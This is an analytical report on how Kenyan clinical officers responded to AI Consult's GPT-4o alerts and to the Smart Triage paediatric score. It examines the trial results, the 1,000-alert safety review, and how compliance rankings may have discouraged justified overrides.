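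OpenAI, which supplied the model, gives the more practical explanation that officers had to press a button to request help, and doing so interrupted the visit. The other account also attributes the problem to the button, but says officers didn't press it because they felt sure of themselves. Both reasons probably applied to the same officers on different days.

Agweyu and colleagues also see unjustified confidence as a recurring obstacle to useful AI advice. They cite a Google study with simulated patients, in which nurse practitioners and physician associates assisted by an AI system appeared to do better than more highly trained doctors. The doctors were more confident in their diagnoses and plans but no more accurate. If the same is true in Kenya, clinical officers would be less prone to overconfidence than the doctors above them.

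Confidence in one's own plan could nevertheless explain much of what the safety review found. An officer who is attached to a plan will disregard advice to change it and welcome advice that approves it, whether or not the plan is sound. Automation bias would explain the remaining cases, in which officers adopted a harmful suggestion they had not thought of themselves. Officers who are attached to their plans need a prompt to reconsider, such as a more insistent warning, while those who adopt harmful suggestions need more time and more reason to doubt what they read. Penda chose the more insistent warning, in the form of version 2's automatic alerts.

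## Kenya, early 2025: automatic alerts and managers' efforts to get them followed

In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version of AI Consult, which checked officers' notes automatically, without officers having to press a button. Half of the officers received it. During the first month, they left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Managers then began to coach the officers and rank them by how often they left an alert unresolved, and the share of visits with an unresolved alert fell by about half. Physicians who reviewed the notes also found fewer errors. The campaign probably improved care on average, but officers got no credit under its main measure for rejecting a wrong alert.

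### How version 2 worked

Version 2 ran a check whenever an officer finished typing in one of five parts of the record (chief complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications) and moved to another field. The system sent GPT-4o the relevant entries so far, along with instructions for that stage of the visit. The instructions described the clinic and gave examples of each level of severity, and some also summarised Kenyan guidelines. The model returned a colour, a reason and an action to consider.

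The officer could open or ignore a yellow ringing bell, the signal between the green tick and the red pop-up. After acknowledging a red alert, the officer could change the decision, which triggered a new check, or keep it and continue. Korom and colleagues mention no requirement to give a reason for keeping it. In one of their examples, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. The officer removed the drug after receiving a red alert against it.

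The instructions rated severe headache with very high blood pressure in late pregnancy as red, with advice to prepare for referral. But if an officer diagnosed possible meningitis or appendicitis and the notes were plausible but inconclusive, the diagnosis check was supposed to return yellow, even though it would advise urgent referral or more tests. An officer who did not open the bell would miss that advice. The officer might still be alerted later, because the treatment check was supposed to return red if a clearly needed referral was missing.

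The instructions also contradicted themselves in places. A cough recorded without a breathing rate or oxygen level counted as yellow in one part of the first check and as red in another. Every check was a new conversation, so the model had no record of its earlier advice. That may be why one officer complained that the model "keeps on changing the approach of management".

Penda fixed several other problems during testing. The first design had no green tick, so officers waited in case an alert was coming. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert set off a check of the officer's half-finished notes, which could produce another red alert. Penda also relaxed the rules on incomplete histories, because officers could not have satisfied them without drastically changing how they took notes.

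### Advice that came too late

Penda first considered running checks only when the patient moved to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient, so Penda decided to run the checks as officers finished each field.

In the first month, the advice often still came too late. Penda staff watched officers at work in every clinic and found that responses had become slow because the system was handling so many requests at once. Engineers rewrote the software and brought the average wait below three seconds.

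Some of the delay came from officers typing their notes after the consultation. They might then see an alert about a drug that the patient had already collected. Following the advice would have meant finding the patient and taking the medicine back, so an officer who dismissed the alert may still have agreed with it entirely.

Penda coached officers to type as they went and wait for the check before taking the next step. This made the advice more usable, but visits took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes for officers with the tool and 13.0 for colleagues without it. The gap was largest in visits with many checks, which suggests that officers spent the extra time responding to the advice. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who uses AI Consult, estimates in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients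 an hour, often without a specialist to call on.

Njeri also describes an alert that came in time for her to act on it. She thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, until she got a yellow message to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Because the boy was still in the room and the check needed only a stethoscope, an officer who doubted the message could have tested it just as easily.

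### Fewer errors, mainly after the first month

Penda randomly assigned half of the officers in each of 15 Nairobi clinics to have the tool, AI Consult. The study compared 57 officers who had it with 49 who did not, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the second group, AI Consult ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its alerts but did not display them. OpenAI paid for the study, and staff from OpenAI and Penda, which both had an interest in a good result, analysed the data and wrote the paper together.

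The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI lists 20,859 visits in the group with AI Consult, while the paper lists 20,589, so two digits were probably swapped. The discrepancy does not affect the findings on errors, which come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes without knowing which officers had the tool.

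The table shows how much lower the error rate was among officers with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | First month | 1 March to 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

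In the first month, the differences in diagnosis and treatment were small enough to be due to chance. From March, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

Korom and colleagues credit much of this improvement to the managers' campaign, which began in March. But by then the software was also faster and more reliable, and the officers had had a month's practice. Penda randomised access to the tool but not the coaching, so the study does not show how much each of these contributed. The improvement is also less certain than it looks in the table. A rough calculation from the published intervals indicates that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two periods about 18% of the time for diagnosis and 7% for treatment.

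The physicians judged only what officers had written, and two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490), so better record-keeping may explain part of the large improvement in histories. That explanation is less convincing for the fall in unsuitable prescriptions, from 59.4% of visits to 52.3%.

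The results for triage decisions were weaker. The physicians thought a referral was missing in 14.5% of visits without the tool and 12.6% with it, and that an escalation of care was missing in 11.1% without it and 10.7% with it. Both differences could be due to chance. Unsuitable referrals fell from 1.6% to 0.8%, but this difference was only just statistically significant and was one of 25 such comparisons. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could also be due to chance.

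### How managers got officers to follow the alerts

Penda measured officers' responses by the left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the final signal in at least one category was still red. The rate started at 35–40% in both groups. Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them "generally high quality" and concluded that officers were too often failing to act on good advice. OpenAI attributes this to officers not knowing how important the alerts were. Some officers may not have seen them, since early in that first month the pop-ups did not appear reliably.

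From March, each clinic had a peer champion, an officer already performing well who encouraged colleagues to use the tool. Champions gave weekly feedback, and they and branch managers coached officers one to one. In training sessions, senior clinicians presented real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert. The coaching covered the tool's limitations as well as its strengths, but Korom and colleagues mention no session on cases in which an officer had been right to reject an alert. Such cases would have given officers practice in recognising bad advice.

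Managers also sent each officer their left-in-red rate and showed which tenth of their peers they fell into. Their position surprised many officers. Penda publicly recognised those who used the tool well, and the paper does not mention bonuses or penalties. Clinical leaders could inspect the notes, alerts and final record for more than 8,000 checks a day. *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (Park, 2025) reports that the company also received automatic evaluations of officers' strengths and weaknesses, which it hoped to use for individual training.

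The left-in-red rate fell to about 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it, but officers' responses varied. At the 10th percentile (a lower rate than about 90% of colleagues), the rate fell from 20% of visits at the start to zero by the end. Officers in the middle of the group also improved, but those at the 90th percentile got worse towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that these officers were "generally disengaged". That may be right, but some may have had harder cases or better reasons to disagree, and these explanations can't be distinguished using the rate alone.

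Officers also began to trigger fewer red alerts on the first check. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% without it. Korom and colleagues see this as evidence of learning, and the fall in physician-rated errors supports that interpretation. But some officers may have learned only what to type to avoid a red alert. The study did not test how officers would perform without the tool, so it cannot show whether they gained lasting skill.

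Officers could still refuse alerts after the coaching campaign, and they left many unresolved. By the end, 35% of visits began with a red signal and 20% ended with one. Assuming no visits turned red later, officers left the signal in place in more than half of the visits that began with one.

### Why a low left-in-red rate can mislead

Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a high left-in-red rate can mean that officers did not see the alerts, did not read them or chose not to act on them, and they call all three "failure modes". But the tool's designers were relying on officers to read the alerts and reject the wrong ones.

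Officers' comments in Penda's survey include two probable examples. One officer prescribed injections for patients who were vomiting too much to keep tablets down, and reported getting a red alert even after recording the reason. Another complained that giving a single immediate dose produced a red alert about incomplete treatment. If the officers were right about their patients, their left-in-red rate got worse each time they stuck to a sound decision.

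Suppose an officer sees 100 patients and receives red alerts for 40 of them, and four of those alerts are wrong. If the officer follows the 36 correct alerts and rejects the four wrong ones, their left-in-red rate is 4%. A colleague who follows all 40 alerts makes four patients' care worse but has a rate of zero and ranks higher. By the end of the study, about a tenth of Penda's officers had a rate of zero, so the first officer could have missed the top decile despite perfect judgement.

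But a rate of zero does not prove that officers obey alerts blindly. If an alert flags possible meningitis, the officer can examine the child, record that the neck is not stiff and keep the original plan. The new note may turn the signal green. The officer has then overridden the advice by giving the software information it lacked, and the case counts as a success. The same note would have the same effect if the officer typed it without examining the child.

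Penda can reply, with good reason, that the campaign was aimed at a real problem and that errors fell. The study compared randomly assigned officers, so its results include any errors that officers made by giving in to bad alerts, as far as the physicians could detect them. Red signals also tended to identify poorer care. The next table shows the share of visits in which physicians found an error in each category, grouped by the final signal in that category. It includes officers in shadow mode, who saw no signals.

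| Final signal | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

For diagnosis and treatment, an officer would usually have been wise to take a red alert seriously. But physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits where the diagnosis signal stayed red. Some of those alerts were probably wrong, and others concerned problems the physicians considered less serious, such as a missing secondary diagnosis. For tests, the signals were unrelated to the errors physicians found. This may be partly because physicians did not count ordering unnecessary tests as an error, although it could produce a red alert.

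The campaign probably raised *F*, the share of right advice that officers followed. The study did not measure *R*, the share of wrong advice that they rejected, so *R* could have fallen while care improved overall. That trade-off would be reasonable if wrong alerts were rare and mostly harmless, but not if officers learned to follow the software's advice in the few cases where it was dangerous.

Penda surveyed officers about quality, satisfaction and whether they would recommend the tool, but did not ask whether the rankings had ever led them to change a decision they believed was right. All 36 officers with the tool who responded thought it improved their care, though another 21 did not respond. Njeri compares AI Consult to a superior telling her how she is doing. An officer may welcome such guidance and still find it hard to contradict, especially when managers can see who has done so.

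Penda could have kept the pressure on careless officers without discouraging careful ones by having a senior clinician review a sample of each officer's unresolved alerts. The clinician could have removed the justified overrides before Penda calculated the rate. This would have taken time, but Penda was already collecting the notes and coaching officers individually.

### Did officers ignore alerts before two deaths?

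Press coverage has presented the study's two deaths as a warning against ignoring AI. Sofi, a doctoral researcher writing for the news site iAfrica, writes that both deaths were potentially preventable "if AI alerts had been followed" and that red alerts were "ignored" in one case. The patient safety reports in the study do not support this account of the officers' choices.

One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer was in the group without the tool and could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. That officer had the tool, and it produced several red alerts advising the officer to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer saw them. The visit was early in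 the first month, before Penda tracked acknowledgements and while red alerts were not reliably visible.

The paper's discussion section may have encouraged the misreading. It describes both deaths as potentially preventable with "correct AI Consult use" and adds that officers ignored critical alerts in some cases. The advice might have saved both patients, but neither case shows that an officer considered and rejected it. In the infant's case, the alert never appeared on the screen, yet it would count toward the left-in-red rate in the same way as a deliberate refusal.

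Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose officers had AI Consult. In three of the seven, including the infant's death, red or yellow advice would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the officer had seen and followed it. In another three, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In the seventh, it had too little information to help. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice created a new risk, but staff could report only the problems they noticed.

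### Errors that the alerts missed

The three cases in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course involved a child wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, a drug unsafe in early pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection. In each case, the officer would have had to question their own plan without being prompted.

Such errors were common in the physicians' sample. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the diagnosis signal ended green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the treatment signal ended green. Some of these may reflect disagreement between physicians rather than clear mistakes, but they are too frequent for a green signal to mean that a plan is safe.

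If an officer clicked on the tick, a message explained why the plan was acceptable and often advised proceeding. Njeri likes having a "second thumbs-up or thumbs-down" on her work. That reassurance may help a capable officer working without a colleague but, as with version 1, it could also discourage rechecking. The study's figures combine officers who saw the ticks with those who did not, so they cannot show whether the ticks discouraged rechecking. Comparing the two groups' errors in green visits would give some evidence, though the tool also changed which visits ended green.

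Most errors, however, were in visits that ended yellow. Using the confidence intervals to estimate how many visits ended in each colour puts roughly 55% of diagnostic errors under yellow, 30% under green and 15% under red. For treatment errors, the shares were about 65%, 10% and 25%. Managers who followed the left-in-red rate were therefore looking at visits with only a minority of the errors, and an officer could reach the top decile without ever opening a yellow bell.

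## Kenya, mid-2025: a randomized trial and a review of 1,000 red alerts

Four days after the early-2025 study ended, researchers began enrolling patients in a randomized trial of AI Consult in the same clinic network. This time nobody added incentives or enforcement to make officers follow the alerts. Officers with the tool wrote better notes, but their patients did not clearly fare better. Physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe, but considered the officer's response justified in only 28% of cases. Officers rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but still at least partly followed most unsafe alerts.

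### How the trial worked

Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use either version 2 of AI Consult (52 officers) or the same record system with the tool switched off (51 officers). They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had seen the software's advice on one patient could not realistically forget it when treating the next.

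The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis. Research assistants, who did not know which officers had the tool, phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a delayed referral or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the officer's group.

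The trial was more independent than the earlier study, which OpenAI had paid for and helped to analyse. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

Officers may have felt pressure even without added enforcement, because audits, peer review and performance feedback were a normal part of work at Penda. Many officers in both groups had probably used AI Consult before, and some had recently received rankings based on their unresolved alerts. If officers in the control group had already learned from the tool, the trial would underestimate its effect.

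The researchers excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral on arrival. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the most urgent triage decisions, though it includes patients whose illness looked mild at first but turned out to be serious.

### Why the adjusted result favours the tool

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not, which works out to an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08. The main estimate, however, was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), meaning the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool.

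An adjusted result can point in the opposite direction from the raw one when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. In this invented example, the tool does better in each of two clinics and worse overall:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
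| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

Most of the patients with the tool attended clinic A, where failure was more common anyway. Comparing patients within each clinic removes that disadvantage.

The real trial was similarly lopsided. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, compared with 90 and 585 at Pipeline. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between clinics and between officers, and gave officers with very many patients less influence than they have in the raw totals. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's estimate was very uncertain.

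The paper does not give the number of failures at each clinic, so readers cannot check how much of the reversal comes from the uneven spread. The correction from an odds ratio of 1.08 to 0.77 is large, and it implies that patients in the tool group had roughly 40% higher odds of failure to begin with. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public described "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", but the number of failures did not fall. The 23% is the model's estimate, and its interval includes no effect.

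### Why the trial could miss a modest benefit

The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The control group's failure rate was the 2% they had assumed, although they write that failures were rarer than anticipated. The difficulty was the size of the effect they had planned for, since few changes to primary care halve the number of patients who fail to recover.

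A rough calculation using the trial's assumptions suggests that reliably detecting a 23% reduction would take 40,000 to 50,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000 for a "meaningful difference". That figure may refer to hospitalisations and deaths, which would require a trial of over 100,000 patients, according to the paper.

The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If officers' failure to reject bad alerts had harmed one patient in 1,000, the tool group would have included about five such patients. That is too few to distinguish from chance, and any benefit from good alerts could have masked the harm.

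In the main analysis, 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's serious adverse events to AI Consult. The abstract calls the tool "safe", but the discussion warns against reading the similar numbers as proof of equal safety.

### Better notes in consultations of the same length

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the record system let officers copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care patients received.

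The researchers' measures of actual practice improved much less. Officers with and without the tool used antibiotics correctly about equally often. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible patients with the tool and 5.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In both groups, fewer than 6% of patients whom officers identified as at risk of diabetes were tested for it. Spending on antibiotics fell modestly, by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents.

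Referral is the outcome closest to triage, but there is little evidence on it. PATH, the health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, wrote in its summary of the plan, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), that the trial would determine whether the tool influenced decisions to refer patients for more advanced care. The main text of the published paper compares referral rates only for young children who might need a nutritionist. Officers with the tool referred 34% of these children and officers without it referred 29%, a difference that could again be due to chance.

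The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The middle half of visits took between 8 and 17 minutes with the tool and between 7 and 17 without it, and a statistical test found that visits with the tool were slightly longer. Korom and colleagues had found a gap of more than three minutes earlier that year, when managers were coaching officers to wait for the checks and respond to them. Officers had gained practice since then, and they may also have been paying less attention to the alerts.

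Keeping consultations the same length helps waiting patients, but it does not show that officers had time to question the advice. Spending five minutes re-examining a child or phoning a senior colleague would take up nearly half of a typical visit. The longer visits did not get noticeably longer, as they should have if officers had often done this.

### How officers responded to 1,000 red alerts

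For the alert review, the panel rated the advice in each red alert, judged from the record whether the officer had followed it, and decided whether the officer's response was clinically justified. The paper's flow diagram gives the number of cases on each path, and these add up to every total in the text.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
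| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| **All alerts** | **195** | **573** | **232** | **1,000** |

The panel considered 91.8% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. They were plainly able to disregard a red alert, but these percentages don't show whether they disregarded the right ones.

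Officers did not follow 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). If they had been equally likely to follow both kinds, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. That calculation treats every alert as independent, although the same officers answered many of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 1% figure suggests. With only 42 unsafe alerts, the true rate at which officers did not follow them could plausibly be between 27% and 56%.

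Officers were more likely to reject unsafe advice outright than safe advice, and less likely to follow it in part. Less encouragingly, they followed unsafe advice in full about as often as safe advice (21% of unsafe alerts and 20% of safe ones).

Officers also rejected a larger share of the alerts the panel rated definitely safe (26%) than of those it rated mostly safe (18%). One possible reason is that the definitely safe alerts more often contained a single request, which an officer either met or did not, while the mostly safe ones combined several suggestions. That would fit with officers partly following 70% of the mostly safe alerts but only 47% of the definitely safe ones.

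Partial following also makes *R* and *F* hard to estimate. *R* was 40% if only outright rejection of unsafe advice counts, and 79% if every officer who partly followed an unsafe alert left out the dangerous part. For safe advice, *F* was 20% if officers had to follow all of it and 78% if following some was enough. The review does not show which parts officers followed, so when an alert contained one good suggestion and one bad one, it is unclear which one an officer who partly followed it chose.

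The 40% figure is close to the 42% from the 2024 review of version 1, but the two reviews defined harmful advice differently. The newer figure is better evidence in one respect, because in the 2024 review an officer could appear to follow harmful advice by changing nothing. A red alert normally flags a problem in the record, so following it usually requires a change.

### What "not justified" can mean

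The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses not justified. Its verdict depended heavily on how fully the officer had complied:

| Officer's response | Justified | Not justified | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully followed | 180 | 15 | 92% |
| Partly followed | 86 | 487 | 15% |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 | 8% |

In most of the unjustified responses, therefore, the officer had followed part of the alert's advice. The diagram does not link each alert's rating to the verdict on the officer. Based on the totals, however, at least 188 of the 206 rejections of safe advice must have been judged unjustified, as must at least 446 of the 532 cases in which officers partly followed safe advice.

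Officers fully followed 180 safe alerts, and the panel considered 180 of the full-compliance decisions justified. Officers rejected 17 unsafe alerts, and the panel considered 18 rejections justified. This may be a coincidence, but the totals would be about the same if the panel had approved almost only of officers who followed good advice or rejected bad advice. In that case, the 71.6% would mainly reflect that officers often departed from advice the panel liked, and would be little evidence about their reasons.

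The panel could not easily discover those reasons because it worked from the notes, as the software had. For example, a red alert might call for a malaria test, but the patient shows the officer a slip from another clinic with a negative result from the day before. The officer moves on without recording it. A physician reading the file would see a feverish patient, sensible advice and no test, so the officer's sound decision would look careless.

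Other cases could also be recorded as an officer ignoring safe advice without justification. The officer might have counted the child's breaths, as advised, but not entered the number. The patient might have refused a test because of its price, or left before the officer typed the notes and the alert appeared. The officer might also have dismissed a correct warning without reading it, and only in this case would the officer clearly be at fault.

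Reviewers can judge care more accurately if they see the patient. In Nigeria, Sautmann, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, had physicians at the clinic examine the same patients before judging the care plans. A cheaper remedy at Penda would be the written reason that Sánchez recommends, at least for red alerts left unresolved. Officers could type "no" or "done" to dismiss the box, but even a partial set of honest reasons would help reviewers tell whether an officer chose to override an alert or missed it.

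### Too little deference, poor selection or missing notes

Officers may have deferred too little to the AI. They rejected 206 safe alerts and followed 25 unsafe ones at least in part, a ratio of about eight to one. The 2024 and early-2025 studies also found that officers left helpful advice unused. Telling officers to "be more sceptical of the AI" would address the less common error, following unsafe advice, but might lead them to reject more safe advice.

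However, the number of alerts does not show which problem did more harm. One dangerous drug may do more harm than eight missing blood-pressure readings, and the review did not report how serious the consequences of each decision could have been.

The 72% figure may also overstate how many responses were wrong in a way that mattered. By the end of the earlier study, about a third of visits began with a red signal. If that held during the trial and most visits had one alert, roughly a quarter of patients would have had an unjustified decision, but only 2.2% had a treatment failure within two weeks. This suggests that "not justified" included many minor departures and incomplete notes. It doesn't show that the officers were right, because many people with coughs and fevers recover whatever the clinic does.

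Missing documentation cannot explain everything. The same panel rated notes more highly when officers had the tool, and following a dangerous alert in full is a clinical error, not just a documentation error. Officers caught unsafe advice more often than chance would predict but still missed a good deal of it. Most likely, they used too little good advice and screened out too little bad advice, and poor records make both problems look larger than they were, though the published figures do not show by how much.

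### What officers say about the advice

Vyonne Njeri, the officer who found the baby's heart defect after a yellow alert, told NPR that she finds about half of the recommendations helpful and the rest less helpful but seldom wrong. She also values the tool as a reminder of protocols and new guidelines.

Her description can be reconciled with the panel's ratings. Advice can be safe and appropriate but still not help the officer reading it, perhaps because she has already done what it recommends or because the answer would not change the treatment. Njeri might reasonably dismiss such an alert, while the panel, asked about safety and appropriateness, could rate the advice highly and her response as unjustified.

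Suppose an officer sees 30 patients in a shift and gets ten red alerts. If 4.2% of the alerts are unsafe, the officer will get an unsafe one about every two or three shifts, among some two dozen others that are sound or at least harmless. Unsafe alerts at that rate matter to patients, but they are rare enough that an officer may stop expecting them.

Njeri is only one officer. The Gates Foundation, which funded the trial, also supports NPR's global health team, though NPR states that it alone is responsible for the content. The trial paper includes no interviews with its participants about rejecting alerts. It cites interviews by Obong’o and colleagues as evidence that officers felt the tool preserved their autonomy, but those interviews were about version 1, which had no automatic alerts. They cannot show how free officers felt to dismiss a red pop-up after months of coaching and rankings.

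### How far the results carry

All 16 clinics belonged to one private, mostly urban network with electronic records, regular audits and feedback to officers. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that these high standards left less room for improvement, so the tool might help more elsewhere. That is plausible when the tool's advice is good, but bad advice could be harder to reject elsewhere, because an officer alone in a rural dispensary has no colleague nearby to ask. Officers with and without the tool also worked side by side in the trial clinics and could exchange ideas, which would narrow the difference between the two groups.

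The researchers used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and describe their findings as a benchmark for that time. Newer models may well give fewer unsafe recommendations, but officers would not necessarily get better at catching the remaining ones. They could get worse if errors became so rare that checking seemed pointless. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who was not involved in the trial, warned in the same NPR report that approved AI can still cause harm and that "oversight has to stay active". For AI Consult, that would include repeating the alert review whenever Penda changed the model.

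The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* acknowledges that applying the results to richer countries needs separate evaluation where standards of care are already high.

The two-week follow-up was also too short to capture some effects, such as better control of a chronic disease. The researchers have promised that, within a year of the paper's publication in June 2026, they will release the software's inputs and outputs and the panel's individual ratings for the 2,000 visits reviewed in depth. If the release includes the panel's verdicts on the alerts, other researchers could see which rejections the panel considered justified and what the officers had written when they rejected the alerts.

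## Public facilities in East Africa: triage and treatment algorithms

Penda's clinics had electronic records, regular audits and colleagues within reach. Public facilities often have fewer staff, tests and supervisors, which should make wrong advice harder to reject. Studies of three other tools help test this. Smart Triage sorts sick children by urgency at hospitals in Uganda and Kenya, ePOCT+ guides the treatment of children in Tanzanian primary care, and NCDAI advises on chronic disease in Kiambu County, Kenya. Researchers have published very little on how often staff rejected wrong advice from any of these tools. The studies provide more evidence about the last steps of an override. In public hospitals, staff who know what a child needs often cannot provide it because the drug is out of stock or nobody is free to give it.

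### How Smart Triage scores a child

Smart Triage advises only on urgency. A health worker enters nine items into an app: the child's age, temperature, heart rate, oxygen saturation and upper-arm circumference (a measure of nutrition), whether the child has difficulty breathing, swelling or pallor, and whether the parent thinks the child is sick enough to need admission. The app combines them using logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Mawji, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Smart triage*, derived the weights from 1,612 children at Jinja Regional Referral Hospital, a public hospital in eastern Uganda:

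ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −32.888 + 0.252 × √age + 0.016 × heart rate + 0.819 × temperature − 0.022 × arm circumference + 0.048 × oxygen term + 1.793 × parent's concern + 1.012 × difficulty breathing + 1.814 × swelling + 1.506 × pallor

Here *p* is the probability that the child needs more than a day in hospital. Age is in months, temperature in degrees Celsius and arm circumference in millimetres. The oxygen term rises as saturation falls. Each of the last four items counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

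For a two-year-old with a temperature of 38.5°C, a heart rate of 140, an arm circumference of 140 mm, an oxygen saturation of 96% and none of the last four items, the formula gives a probability of about 25%, which makes the child a priority case. If the mother says the child needs admission, the probability rises to about 67% and the child becomes an emergency. The software requires an answer about the mother's opinion, so no one has to remember to enter it.

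The table shows how the formula sorted the Jinja children.

| Category | Probability | Children | Admitted | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-urgent (green) | 8% or less | 666 | 36 (5%) | 0 |
| Priority (yellow) | Over 8%, up to 40% | 628 | 116 (18%) | 2 |
| Emergency (red) | Over 40% | 318 | 223 (70%) | 9 |

The hospital's clinicians made these admission decisions without the score. They sent home two children who later died, both of whom the score put in the emergency category. The score also gave an emergency result for 95 children whom the hospital did not admit, so a clinician who trusted every such result would have acted on many false alarms.

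In use, the app adds danger signs from the World Health Organization's paper triage guideline, which make a child an emergency or priority case regardless of the formula's result. *Comparison between the Smart Triage model and the Emergency Triage Assessment* found that, at two Kenyan public hospitals, the formula placed children in more urgent categories than the paper guideline did, and adding the danger signs raised them further. Staff will therefore probably see more false alarms than with the paper guideline.

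Newborns are the main exception. *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group* (Zhang, Wiens and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on 11,595 children under five in Uganda and Kenya. Given two children, only one of whom was admitted or died, the formula ranked that child as sicker 81% of the time. Among newborns the figure was 62%, where guessing would give 50%. At the cut-off for non-urgent cases, the formula missed about 32% of newborns who needed hospital care, compared with 15% of all under-fives who needed it. The researchers recalculated the weights and cut-offs for newborns in response. A nurse who knows about this weakness has a reason to doubt a green result for a ten-day-old baby even if nothing about the baby seems unusual.

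### Acting against a category

After triage, the carer wears a red, yellow or green lanyard, and a dashboard shows each child's category, location and waiting time. *Smart triage*, the study protocol (Mawji, Li and colleagues, 2020), gave the hospitals' triage nurses the app as a guide and required a health worker to assess every child, whatever the category. Clinical officers therefore mostly see the advice as the colour of a lanyard, and they can override a green one simply by calling the child in early.

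But to do that, the officer has to notice the child, and officers spend most of the day in a consulting room. A wrong green result harms the child during the wait, so an assessment at the end of the queue may come too late.

A nurse who disagrees with the category can also change it indirectly, through the answers they enter. One question is whether the child has difficulty breathing "compared to a well child", which leaves room for judgement. If the nurse answers yes because the child looks ill, the category may rise, and the record will show that the nurse agreed with the software. Penda's officers could similarly clear a red alert by adding a note.

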